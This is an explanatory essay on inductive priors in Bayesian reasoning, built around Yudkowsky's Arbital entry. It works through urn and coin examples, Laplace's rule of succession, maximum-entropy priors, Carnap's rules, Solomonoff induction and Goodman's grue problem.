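# Inductive priors on Arbital: priors that let an agent learn from experience

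## What is an inductive prior, and where does Arbital's entry come from?

An inductive prior is a state of belief, held before seeing any evidence, that lets its holder learn from evidence. The term comes from Bayesian probability theory, in which probabilities measure how strongly someone believes something and Bayes' rule determines how new observations change those beliefs. Two people who see the same events and apply the rule correctly can still draw opposite conclusions if they start with different beliefs, and some starting beliefs make learning impossible.

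Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), wrote a two-paragraph entry on inductive priors for Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment and mathematics. In *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong team (2025) recalls that Arbital was meant to succeed Wikipedia, and estimates that Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words for it. Before the project ended in 2017, its makers explained in *What's up with Arbital?* that they could not find enough people willing to spend the time on good explanations of mathematics. The LessWrong team and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's alignment nonprofit, have since moved the content to LessWrong, the forum on rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the last edit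 to the entry, *Inductive prior*, as made on 3 March 2016 by So8res, the user name of MIRI's Nate Soares.

Yudkowsky's *Inductive prior* defines the term as a state of belief "conducive to learning when the evidence finally appears". One example is the prior behind Laplace's Rule of Succession, an eighteenth-century formula for predicting the next result from a count of past ones. Someone who starts with this prior and watches a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time will come to expect tails with probability 3/4. By contrast, someone who starts with the maximum-entropy prior, which assigns every sequence of heads and tails the same probability, still gives heads a 50% chance after thirty heads in a row. Another example of an inductive prior is Solomonoff induction, which uses all possible computer programs to predict any sequence. Yudkowsky describes it as far more powerful than Laplace's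 rule but impossible to run on any physical hardware.

Arbital's *Inductive prior* links to four related entries. Yudkowsky posted *Laplace's Rule of Succession* (2016) two weeks before Soares's edit, and remarks there that the proof of the rule illustrates the core idea of an inductive prior. In *Solomonoff induction* (2015), he describes an ideal predictor that weights every computable forecasting method by its simplicity. LessWrong's *Universal prior*, listed under "Inductive prior" as a special case, describes a prior that gives positive probability to every thinkable hypothesis, for some reasonable meaning of "every". In *Ignorance prior*, Yudkowsky has in mind a prior that is simple to describe and also good for learning, and he again uses Laplace's prior as his example. But a simple prior isn't necessarily good for learning. Giving every sequence the same probability is about as simple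 as a description can be, and Yudkowsky himself uses it as an example of a prior that leaves an agent unable to learn anything.

### Predictions as ratios

A prior is the probability distribution someone holds before seeing some evidence, and a posterior is the distribution they hold afterwards. By Bayes's rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true), divided by the total probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses.

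Suppose a bag contains either only red balls or equal numbers of red and white balls, and you think the two possibilities are equally likely. You draw a red ball and put it back. An all-red bag would always yield a red ball, and a mixed bag would do so half the time, so the probability that the bag is all red rises from 1/2 to 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. This revision is called Bayesian updating. The probability that the next ball is red is now 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

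There is another route to 5/6. Before the first draw, the probability of two reds in a row was 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8, and the probability of red on the first draw was 3/4. Dividing 5/8 by 3/4 gives 5/6 again, with no mention of a posterior over bags. In general:

P(next is red, given the history) = P(the history followed by red) ÷ P(the history)

So a probability for every possible sequence determines what an agent will predict after every possible history. Bags and hidden frequencies are ways of arriving at those probabilities, and the predictions depend only on the probabilities.

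Yudkowsky built his account of priors on this fact in two essays of April 2007, "Inductive Bias" and "Priors as Mathematical Objects". Introductions to Bayes's rule often use "prior" for a single number, such as the share of women who have breast cancer, which a mammogram result then revises. Yudkowsky follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in treating that number as one small part of a person's prior information, which also includes beliefs about how reliable mammograms are. To represent all of this information as one object, he imagines a short computer program that takes a count of the red and white balls drawn so far and returns the probability that the next is red. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to the successive draws in a sequence gives the probability of that sequence. Doing this for every sequence of ten draws produces a table with 2^10 = 1,024 rows. The probability of red after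 two whites, for example, is the sum of the rows that begin WWR divided by the sum of the rows that begin WW. Tyrrell_McAllister (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Priors as Mathematical Objects*, calls the result a giant look-up table and adds that no actual reasoner would store one. The table is useful because probability theory can operate on it but not on a program.

### One urn, three priors

Yudkowsky's example is an urn of ten red and white balls from which someone draws without putting any back. On the five-and-five prior, the urn holds exactly five balls of each colour. On the unknown-frequency prior, someone picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and then made each ball red with that probability. On the fair-coin prior, a separate toss of a fair coin decided the colour of each ball. (In Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* (2007) a monkey throws in the balls and picks red a quarter of the time;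 "Priors as Mathematical Objects" needs even odds, so that all three priors agree about any single draw.)

Before anyone has drawn a ball, all three priors give a 50% probability of red for any single draw, including the fourth. If the first three balls are red, the priors give different probabilities that the fourth will be red too. On the five-and-five prior, two of the remaining seven balls are red, so the probability is 2/7. On the unknown-frequency prior, it is 4/5 by Laplace's rule, which adds one to the count of reds and divides by the count of draws plus two. On the fair-coin prior, it is still 1/2, because the coins had no influence on each other.

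The sequence probabilities show where the difference was all along.

| | Five-and-five | Unknown frequency | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(any given draw is red) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P(RRR) | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| P(RRRR) | 1/42 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| P(red after RRR) | 2/7 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| P(RWWRR) | 5/126 | 1/60 | 1/32 |
| P(RRRRR) | 1/252 | 1/6 | 1/32 |

Yudkowsky works through the sequence RWWRR for the unknown-frequency prior. The chances of each ball, given those before it, are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2, which multiply to 1/60. With five balls of each colour, the chances are 5/10, 5/9, 4/8, 4/7 and 3/6, which multiply to 5/126. With fair coins, each chance is 1/2, and the product is 1/32.

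On the five-and-five prior, the mixed sequence is ten times as probable as five reds in a row. On the unknown-frequency prior it is a tenth as probable, and on the fair-coin prior the two are equally probable. Someone who thinks in advance that uniform runs are likely will see three reds as the start of one, while someone who thinks they are unlikely will expect the other color next.

The probability of a single draw doesn't show any of this because it is a sum over many sequences. The probability that the second ball is red, P(RR) + P(WR), is 1/2 under all three priors: 2/9 + 5/18 on the five-and-five prior, 1/3 + 1/6 on the unknown-frequency prior and 1/4 + 1/4 with fair coins.

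In the comments on "Inductive Bias", a reader named Finney pointed out that in practice nobody knows how the balls got into the urn, and asked how the scheme copes with uncertainty about the process itself. Yudkowsky's answer was to average the three distributions, with a weight of 1/3 each. The result is another distribution over sequences, and so a prior. From the table, the probability of RRR is the average of 1/12, 1/4 and 1/8, and the probability of RRRR is the average of 1/42, 1/5 and 1/16. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of a fourth red after three, which is 481/770, or about 62%. By then the weight on the unknown-frequency story has grown from 1/3 to 6/11, because three reds are most probable under that story. A sixth red would rule out the five-and-five story. Learning which process filled the urn therefore requires only updating this prior.

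### Whether a prior can change

When the economist Barkley Rosser commented on "Inductive Bias" that people are slow to update their priors, Yudkowsky replied, "Priors don't update. That's why they're called 'priors'." He explained that the probability someone gives to the next ball changes, while the distribution over sequences stays the same and is "what does the updating". He said this holds even for an AI that rewrites its own source code, because how it would rewrite itself after each possible history is also part of its initial distribution.

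Rosser found it odd to speak of priors learning, since agents do the learning. Under "Priors as Mathematical Objects", another commenter objected that almost all of the literature uses "updating a prior" for exactly the step-by-step learning Yudkowsky had in mind, and said he liked to picture data as turning one distribution into the next. LessWrong's *Priors* calls the phrase technically incorrect but convenient, because the posterior from one inference serves as the prior for the next.

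After three reds, we remove every row of the table that does not begin RRR and rescale the remaining 128 so that they sum to one. The result gives the same predictions whether we call it a posterior or a new prior. The loose usage is a problem only when "my prior" means a single number. Someone who reports a prior of 4/5 for the next ball has left out how another red would change it. It would rise to 5/6 for someone who started from the unknown-frequency prior, but stay at 4/5 for someone certain from the outset that each ball had a 4/5 chance of being red.

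Another commenter asked whether Bayes's rule already determines how a person learns, whatever they start with. Yudkowsky answered that the rule guarantees only consistency, and that five maps of a city can agree with one another and all be wrong. Learning takes a good prior as well as the rule. He also compared the prior to a camera and the evidence to light. Nearly all the information in a picture comes from the light, but a rock in the same light doesn't produce one.

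A reader who signed as Andrew raised a different problem with the word "prior". He wrote that statisticians would typically call what Yudkowsky was describing a "model". Bayesians traditionally split a model into a likelihood and a prior (perhaps with a further prior on top), though he granted that the line between the parts is unclear. Yudkowsky conceded that "model" might well be the statisticians' term, but he kept Jaynes's notion of prior information, meaning everything one starts out with.

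The urn example shows why the choice of definition matters. In the statisticians' narrower sense, the prior in the unknown-frequency case is the even spread of belief over possible frequencies, and the likelihood is the assumption that each ball is independently red with probability equal to the frequency. The five-and-five and fair-coin cases have no unknown frequency to spread belief over, so the difference between their predictions, 2/7 and 1/2, must come from the likelihood. A distribution over whole sequences accounts for this difference, but a prior in the narrow sense can't. Some statisticians hold a similar view. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) titled a paper *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*.

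Andrew Gelman, who may be the Andrew in the comments, disagrees with Yudkowsky about what a prior distribution represents. In *What is a prior distribution?* (2012), he imagines someone weighing themselves on a bathroom scale and using a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10,000 kilograms, as the prior for their weight. No one believes that about their weight, but the analysis works fine. Gelman therefore prefers to speak of a model that reflects a set of assumptions, which are only sometimes somebody's beliefs. Yudkowsky defines an inductive prior as a state of belief. The arithmetic of sequences is the same under both readings, but asking what a reasoner ought to believe before seeing anything makes sense only under Yudkowsky's.

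### Inductive bias

The title of "Inductive Bias" comes from machine learning, where the term was in use before Yudkowsky adopted it. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined a bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another, other than strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995). His textbook *Machine Learning* defines the inductive bias of a learning algorithm more precisely, as any minimal set of assertions that, when added to the training examples, logically implies each of the algorithm's classifications (reproduced in Riddle's lecture notes, 1999).

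Yudkowsky illustrates it with swans. A rigid program sees one white swan and from then on predicts that every swan will be white. The observation alone doesn't entail this, but adding the premise "all swans are the same colour" makes the prediction a valid deduction, so that premise is the program's bias. Riddle's example is the Candidate-Elimination algorithm, which keeps every rule in a fixed list that fits the examples so far. Its bias is the assumption that the true rule is on the list. If it is, and all the remaining rules give the same answer for a new case, that answer must be right.

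On this definition, a bias is a premise that the learner assumes, and its conclusions follow with certainty. A prior over sequences allows for degrees of certainty, and Yudkowsky proposes it as the more general notion. For example, the unknown-frequency prior makes a fourth red likely but not certain. He also distinguishes inductive bias from statistical bias, a systematic error in one direction, which is always a drawback even when it brings some other benefit. Inductive bias is a systematic direction in how someone revises beliefs, and it helps or hurts depending on whether it concentrates probability on sequences that actually occur.

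LessWrong's *Priors* reserves "inductive prior" for one on which past events become more probable in future. It calls a prior like five-and-five "anti-inductive", since each red ball drawn lowers the probability that the next is red. Yet if the urn really does hold five balls of each colour, 2/7 is exactly the right answer after three reds, and the unknown-frequency prior's 4/5 is badly wrong. By Arbital's wording, "conducive to learning", the five-and-five prior would serve someone with that urn better. Expecting repetition is therefore different from being well placed to learn, and which priors leave an agent well placed to learn depends on the urn.

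## Why does Laplace's prior learn from coin flips while the maximum-entropy prior never does?

Laplace's prior describes a coin with a fixed but unknown bias f, the probability of heads on any flip. It spreads belief evenly over every value of f from 0 to 1. Each flip is evidence about f, and f sets the chances for every later flip, so earlier flips help predict later ones. They would not help someone who already knew f.

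### Two proofs of Laplace's rule

If the bias is f, a particular sequence of M heads and N tails has probability f^M × (1 − f)^N. The prior density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior probability of the sequence is the average of this expression over all values of f:

∫₀¹ f^M (1 − f)^N df = M! N! ÷ (M + N + 1)!

The same sequence with one more head on the end has probability (M + 1)! N! ÷ (M + N + 2)!. Dividing the longer sequence's probability by the shorter one's gives the probability that the next flip is heads, and almost everything cancels:

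P(heads next) = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

In Arbital's entry on the rule, Yudkowsky takes a slightly longer route: he works out the posterior density of f and then averages f over it. In his example, a coin lands heads 4 times in 30 flips, so the probability of heads on the next flip is 5/32.

He also offers a proof without calculus, based on a problem that Thomas Bayes posed. Someone rolls a billiard ball along a table, marks where it stops, and then rolls more balls. The marked ball's position corresponds to f. You learn only how many balls stopped to the left of the mark and how many to the right. Suppose two stopped to the left and three to the right. Counting the marked ball, six balls now lie in a row, so a new ball can stop in any of seven places in the order, three to the left of the marked ball and four to the right. All orderings of the balls are equally likely, so the new ball stops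 on the left with probability 3/7, which matches Laplace's rule. In general, with M balls on the left and N on the right, the new ball has M + 1 possible places on the left and N + 1 on the right.

Bayes's essay containing the result reached the Royal Society in 1763, after his death. Zabell reports in *The Rule of Succession* (1989) that a notebook dates some of the work to between 1746 and 1749. David Hume published his best-known statement of the problem of induction (why past cases should tell us anything about future ones) in 1748, and Zabell suggests that Bayes may have answered it within a year.

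The formula can be proved without assuming a hidden bias. In 1799 the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier considered drawing without replacement from an urn of n balls, with every possible number of white balls from 0 to n equally likely. They got the same formula for every n. Zabell explains that any given sequence of results has the same probability in both set-ups, so they describe the same prior.

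### When every sequence is equally likely

The maximum-entropy prior gives each of the 2^n possible sequences of n flips a probability of 1/2^n. Any one of those sequences followed by heads has a probability of 1/2^(n+1). The probability of heads on the next flip, given the flips so far, is the ratio of the two, which is 1/2 whatever those flips were.

After 30 heads in a row, Laplace's prior gives a probability of 31/32, or about 0.97, that the next flip is heads. After 25 heads in 100 flips, it gives tails a probability of 76/102, or about 0.745. The uniform prior over sequences gives 1/2 in both cases.

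Strictly, the 3/4 in LessWrong's copy of the Arbital entry is the value that Laplace's predictions for tails approach. Laplace's rule amounts to adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record, which pulls every prediction slightly towards 1/2. If exactly a quarter of n flips have landed heads, the prediction for tails falls short of 3/4 by 1/(2n + 4), which is about 0.005 after 100 flips and 0.0005 after 1,000.

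### Independence

The uniform prior can't learn because it makes the flips independent. Any other prior with independent flips has the same defect, however lopsided it is. In Yudkowsky's example, a monkey picks red a quarter of the time. Someone certain of this who draws three reds in a row still gives the next ball a 1/4 chance of being red. This prior strongly favours sequences with more white than red, but the balls carry no information about each other.

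Both priors are even, so evenness alone doesn't prevent learning. Laplace's prior is even over the coin's bias, while the maximum-entropy prior is even over sequences of flips. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, gives an example with two emeralds, each green or blue. A prior that is even over frequencies makes two greens (GG) twice as probable as green then blue (GB), so seeing one green emerald raises the probability that the next is green from 1/2 to 2/3. A prior that is even over sequences makes GG and GB equally probable, so the probability stays at 1/2.

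The gap widens as the sequences get longer. For thirty flips, Laplace's prior gives each possible number of heads, from 0 to 30, a probability of 1/31. Under the uniform prior, the probability of a given number of heads is proportional to the number of sequences that contain it, and 155,117,520 sequences have fifteen heads while only one has thirty. Before the first flip, someone with the uniform prior is therefore about 96% sure that the coin will land heads between ten and twenty times, while someone with Laplace's prior is 35% sure. For a thousand flips, treating every sequence as equally probable means being more than 99% sure that the share of heads will be between 45% and 55%.

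This makes it hard to call either prior *the* state of ignorance. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that no probability distribution represents complete ignorance, because equal probabilities depend on what we count as the alternatives. In an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and you have no idea which. Treating the three equally gives France a probability of 1/3, but if the same possibilities are described as France and the British Isles, equal treatment gives France 1/2. The two coin priors differ by a choice of this kind, and whether the agent can learn depends on that choice.

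Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, remarks that the uniform prior, which gives equal credence to every sequence of black and white ravens, doesn't seem obviously crazy. But to expect another black raven after seeing 100, Schwarz points out, you must have started out thinking 101 black ravens more probable than 100 black ravens followed by a white one, and the laws of probability don't require this.

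Neth credits the logician George Boole with first noticing, in 1854, that a uniform prior rules out inductive learning, and notes that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed the point in 1950. The same idea underlies the no-free-lunch theorem of machine learning, according to which all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy under a uniform prior.

### A millionth part of Laplace's prior

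When badger (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Inductive Bias*, reopened Yudkowsky's essay for discussion, a reader named Schlega doubted the claim that the maximum-entropy prior never learns. Schlega thought that drawing ten red balls in a row would shift belief towards the hypothesis that nearly all the balls are red. Schlega suggested that the problem arises only if you build an unjustified assumption into the prior and then refuse to consider that you were wrong.

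An agent can learn from coin flips even if it gives Laplace's prior very little weight. Suppose it puts one part in a million on Laplace's prior and the rest on the uniform prior over sequences. Thirty heads in a row have a probability of 1/31 under Laplace's prior and 1/2^30 under the uniform one, so seeing them favours Laplace's prior by 2^30/31, or about 35 million to 1. The odds on Laplace's prior go from a million to one against to about 35 to 1 in favour, and the probability of heads on the next flip is about 0.96.

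| Heads in a row | Laplace's prior | Uniform prior | Mixture | Mixture's weight on Laplace's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.009% |
| 20 | 0.955 | 0.5 | 0.522 | 4.8% |
| 25 | 0.963 | 0.5 | 0.761 | 56% |
| 30 | 0.969 | 0.5 | 0.956 | 97% |
| 40 | 0.976 | 0.5 | 0.976 | over 99.99% |

For the first twenty flips, the mixture makes almost the same predictions as a prior that can't learn, but within the next ten its predictions nearly match those of Laplace's prior. The mixture takes longer to learn from a less lopsided coin. After 25 heads in 100 flips, the evidence favours Laplace's prior by only about 52,000 to 1, and the mixture still gives tails a probability of just 0.51. After 50 heads in 200 flips, the ratio is nearly 18 billion to 1, and the mixture gives tails a probability of 0.75.

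Laplace's prior does worse than the maximum-entropy prior on sequences that look like fair coin flips. A particular sequence of thirty flips with fifteen heads is about 4.5 times as probable under the maximum-entropy prior as under Laplace's. Yudkowsky noted in the comments on "Inductive Bias" that a prior can give extra probability to plausible sequences only by taking it from implausible ones. But the possible loss here, a factor of 4.5, is much smaller than the possible gain, a factor of 35 million.

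The same arithmetic explains Yudkowsky's 2013 claim that you need faith in only two things, one of which is that "induction works" has a prior probability that isn't "super-exponentially tiny". (The other is an assumption about infinite orderings, which he needs for trust in mathematics.) In a run of heads, each further head nearly doubles the odds in favour of Laplace's prior. If its starting weight were one in 2^100 (about 10^30), 107 heads in a row would bring the odds to about even. If the weight were one in 2^(2^100), no one would live to see enough flips, and if it were zero, no number of flips would be enough.

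One reader replied that promoting the hypothesis that induction works already takes inductive reasoning. The coin example uses only Bayes's rule, applied to a prior already chosen. But that prior gives a millionth of its probability to the hypothesis that induction works, so it was inductive from the start. The calculation shows that a very small weight on induction is enough, at least against a rival that treats the flips as independent. It doesn't justify assigning that weight, and thirty heads are no evidence against a rival that predicts thirty heads and then tails.

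### Maximum entropy with and without constraints

Maximum-entropy methods are standard tools in physics, engineering and statistics, but whether a maximum-entropy prior can learn depends on which possibilities are counted. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ P log P, measures how evenly it spreads probability over the possibilities, and it is highest when they are all equally probable. Maximising entropy over the coin's bias gives Laplace's prior, while maximising it over the flips gives the prior that never learns. Much of the confusion is about this choice. In the discussion badger opened, Oscar_Cunningham said that the prior he would call "maximum entropy" was the uniform one, which does change with evidence, and jsalvatier supposed that Yudkowsky meant entropy over the draws, not over the parameters of a model.

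Even the maximum-entropy prior "over the bias" is ambiguous. One reader of *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* took it to be the Jeffreys prior. Another thought it was the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule, but added that the definition of entropy depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for the bias.

James Annan asked Yudkowsky in 2007 whether his remark about maximum entropy applied only to the monkey example. Yudkowsky replied that he meant it more generally, but that it didn't cover machine-learning methods that maximise entropy subject to constraints, because those are not literally maximum entropy. He compared a true maximum-entropy distribution to a heat bath, which has too little order to observe or learn anything.

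The constrained version comes from Jaynes. His 1957 principle, quoted in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (Williamson, 2023), is to choose the distribution with "maximum entropy subject to whatever is known". *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* adapts an example from Jaynes about a factory manager who must predict the day's orders for widgets. Past records show averages of 25 red, 50 yellow and 5 green a day. The manager picks the highest-entropy distribution with those averages.

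The apparent learning from experience happens when the manager turns past averages into a constraint on today's orders. A commenter on the post asked what justifies that step, and pointed out that Jaynes himself describes a "poorly informed robot" that assigns probability 1/2^N to every sequence of N results and stays at 1/2 forever. So Jaynes and Yudkowsky agree about the unconstrained case. If the only constraint on a coin is that a quarter of the flips should be heads on average, the maximum-entropy distribution over sequences treats each flip as independent, with a 1/4 chance of heads. This is the monkey's prior again, so further flips can't change its predictions unless someone changes the constraint.

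The philosopher Jon Williamson has defended objective Bayesianism, the view that rational beliefs should fit the evidence and otherwise be as even as possible, against the charge that it rules out learning. In *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, Williamson leaves the learning to statistics. A statistician uses a sample of past results to infer a range for the underlying frequency, say 0.7 to 0.8. With that range as a constraint, maximizing entropy gives 0.7, the value in the range closest to 1/2. Williamson considers it an advantage to keep logic and statistics separate, because the statistician can choose assumptions to suit the case. An agent that works this way can learn, but Yudkowsky's point still holds. The range is evidence about the next flip only if that flip shares a frequency with the earlier ones, and the uniform prior doesn't include that assumption.

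Williamson had offered a different answer in *Inductive Influence* (2007). He represented an objective Bayesian's beliefs as a network in which past observations influence the next one, and showed that this approach can reproduce a family of learning rules, including Carnap's.

### Choosing how fast to learn

Carnap's rules all set the probability of heads after M heads and N tails to (M + λ/2) ÷ (M + N + λ), where λ is a number from zero to infinity. In effect, λ is the number of imaginary flips, half of them heads, added to the record before the first real flip. Laplace's rule has λ = 2. The variant that Yudkowsky gives, (M + 1/2) ÷ (M + N + 1), has λ = 1 and comes from the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight than Laplace's on biases close to 0 and 1. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches the uniform prior over sequences.

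| λ | P(heads) after 30 heads | P(tails) after 25 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (observed frequency) | 1 | 0.750 |
| 1 (Jeffreys) | 0.984 | 0.748 |
| 2 (Laplace) | 0.969 | 0.745 |
| 100 | 0.615 | 0.625 |
| infinite (uniform over sequences) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Carnap gave little guidance on which value of λ to use, as Williamson complains. At λ = 0, you become certain after a single head that the next flip will be heads, which is plainly too fast. The choice between Jeffreys's and Laplace's priors hardly matters after a hundred mixed flips, but it matters more when every flip has landed the same way.

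Laplace's most famous application of the rule was a case of that kind. He took recorded history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. (Arbital's entry gives a slightly different figure.) The Jeffreys prior would double the odds. Yudkowsky cautions that the rule assumes we should treat every possible frequency of sunrise alike, and doesn't justify that assumption. We know how the sun works, and even in Laplace's day "always rises" and "never rises" deserved special weight. Laplace saw at least part of this. His next remark, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Rule of succession*, was that the number is "far greater" for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

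Laplace's prior gives no special weight to the hypothesis that every result will be the same. Zabell shows that under this prior, if the first n results are all the same, the probability that the first N will all be the same is (n + 1) ÷ (N + 1). After 5,000 years in which the sun has risen every day, the probability that it will do so for another 5,000 years is therefore only about one half, and this probability falls towards zero for longer periods. Zabell reports that when Broad drew attention to this result in 1918, people saw it as a serious setback for the attempt to justify induction by probability.

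Yudkowsky's suggestion fixes this. If an agent puts a tenth of its belief on "the sun always rises" and the rest on Laplace's prior, then after 1,826,213 sunrises its odds that the sun always rises are about 200,000 to 1. But someone has to think of the exceptionless rule beforehand and give it its own weight.

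## How does Solomonoff's prior learn, and what can justify choosing it?

Most people soon learn to predict a coin that keeps alternating HTHTHT, but Laplace's prior never does. After an even number of flips, the counts are equal, so Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. After an odd number, heads is one ahead, so the rule slightly favours heads when tails is due. Over 100 flips, these small errors make the sequence about an eighth as probable under Laplace's prior as under the maximum-entropy prior, which doesn't learn.

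Laplace's prior is exchangeable, meaning that any two sequences with the same counts have the same probability, whatever their order. Its prediction after HTHTH must therefore match its prediction after HHHTT. Neth points out that no exchangeable prior ever comes to expect the alternation to continue. Exchangeability suits draws from a well-shaken urn, where the order carries no information, but not tides or text, where it does.

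One could modify Laplace's prior by assigning some probability to "the flips alternate", as with "the sun always rises". But a pattern like HHTHHT would need another modification, and someone would have to think of each pattern beforehand. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed including every pattern that a computer program can describe.

### Weighing every program

Yudkowsky explains the method in a dialogue between Ashley, a sceptical computer scientist, and Blaine, an enthusiast. A hypothesis is a program that reads the bits so far and returns a probability that the next bit is 1. Laplace's rule, which takes a single line of Python, is one such program, and "always return 0.5" is another. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the starting weight.

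Ashley points out that if "0", "1" and "01" are all valid programs, their weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to more than one. The usual remedy is a prefix-free code, in which no valid program is the beginning of another, so if 0111 is a program, 01110 can't be. A program's weight is then the chance that a sequence of fair coin tosses begins with it. No sequence can begin with two different programs, so the weights add up to at most one.

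Bayesian updating does the rest. Multiply each program's weight by the probabilities it gave to the bits that actually occurred, and add up the results:

Sol(s₁…sₙ) = Σ 2^−length(prog) × Π prog's probability for sⱼ, given s₁…sⱼ₋₁

P(next is 1) = Sol(s₁…sₙ1) ÷ [Sol(s₁…sₙ1) + Sol(s₁…sₙ0)]

The sum is over all programs, and the product is over all the bits so far. The second line is the usual ratio of sequence probabilities, rescaled to make up for the weight lost to programs that never return an answer.

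Suppose there are only two programs, a 10-bit program for "every flip is fair" and a 20-bit program for "heads and tails alternate". The fair-coin program starts with 1,024 times the weight of the alternating program. Each flip that fits the alternating pattern halves that ratio, so the weights are equal after 10 such flips. After 20, the alternating program has 1,024 times the weight of the fair-coin program, and the probability that the next flip continues the pattern is above 0.999.

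### The error bound

The main theorem about Solomonoff induction has a two-line proof. A predictor's log loss on a bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that bit. A prediction of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Since the probabilities of successive bits multiply, their losses add.

Now pick any rival program, of length L, that gives the whole sequence x a probability p(x). Sol(x) is a sum of positive terms, one of which is 2^−L × p(x), so Sol(x) can't be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms,

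−log₂ Sol(x) ≤ −log₂ p(x) + L

The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor therefore exceeds the rival's by at most L bits on every sequence of any length. The rescaling can only reduce the loss. On the alternating coin, a 20-bit program limits the total loss to 20 bits, while Laplace's rule keeps losing about one bit per flip indefinitely.

The competing predictor can be any program a computer could run. Yudkowsky treats a newborn's brain wiring as a program of 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits. Each time Solomonoff's predictor gives the next observation half the probability the newborn would, it permanently loses one bit, up to a limit of 600 million. That limit is large, and the theorem doesn't restrict when the losses occur.

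### Why no computer can run it

Some programs run forever without answering, and no general procedure can tell them from programs that are merely slow. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap's inductive logic shows that no shortcut will help. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a short version. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence one bit at a time, based on the predictor's response to the bits so far. If it gives a probability below 1/2 that the next bit is 1, we write 1; otherwise we write 0.

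The predictor never gives more than 1/2 to the bit that comes next, so its log loss is at least one bit per step. A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor's code and outputting the opposite of each prediction, so Solomonoff's predictor would have only a finite total loss on it. No computable predictor can therefore match Solomonoff's on every computable sequence. Putnam's recipe applied to Laplace's rule produces 010101…, the same sequence as the alternating coin.

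Yudkowsky compares Solomonoff's achievement to Claude Shannon's in 1950, when Shannon described how to play perfect chess given unlimited computing power. A reader named gjm, commenting on the LessWrong edition, *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), found the comparison too generous to Solomonoff. Shannon's full search is enormous but finite, and he also described a weaker version that a real machine could run. The nearest equivalent for Solomonoff, gjm suggested, is to run every program of up to N bits for N steps and keep raising N. But this method puts no limit on the error, because a shorter program that has so far produced nothing may still turn out to predict well.

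### Grue emeralds

Solomonoff's prior includes every computable pattern, but how it ranks them depends on the language in which the programs are written. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 how much can depend on a choice of language. Neth applies Goodman's example to the same two emeralds as before. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and observed first, or blue and observed second. It is "bleen" if it is blue and observed first, or green and observed second. The sequence green–blue then consists of two grue emeralds.

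One speaker treats every possible number of green emeralds as equally likely. Another, who thinks in terms of grue, does the same for grue emeralds.

| Prior | GG | GB | BG | BB | P(second green after a green) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over sequences | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Even over number of green | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Even over number of grue | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

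Both speakers follow the same principle but draw opposite lessons from one green emerald. Each can object that the other's word is contrived because its definition mentions the time of observation. An English speaker has to define "grue" that way, and a native speaker of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue and observed first, or bleen and observed second".

Exchangeability, the requirement that order doesn't matter, can rule out either the grue prior or the ordinary one, depending on whether it is applied to green and blue or to grue and bleen. With three emeralds, the grue prior gives GBB a probability of 1/4 and BBG only 1/12, although both contain one green and two blue, so requiring exchangeability for green and blue rules it out. But a grue speaker can require exchangeability for grue and bleen instead, which rules out the ordinary prior. Neth thinks there may be a reason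 to prefer the first requirement, namely that we are sampling at random and an emerald's colour doesn't depend on when someone looks at it. That seems right, but it is a belief about emeralds and sampling that has to be in the prior already. The prior that gives every sequence the same probability, which Neth calls the "Hume point", satisfies both requirements but learns nothing.

### Choosing the machine

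A program's length depends on the programming language, or more formally on the universal Turing machine that runs it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a program that prints zeros forever with one that prints ten zeros and then ones. The first is shorter in Python, but the second is shorter on a "gruesome" machine with different basic operations, so someone who uses that machine may expect a one after ten zeros.

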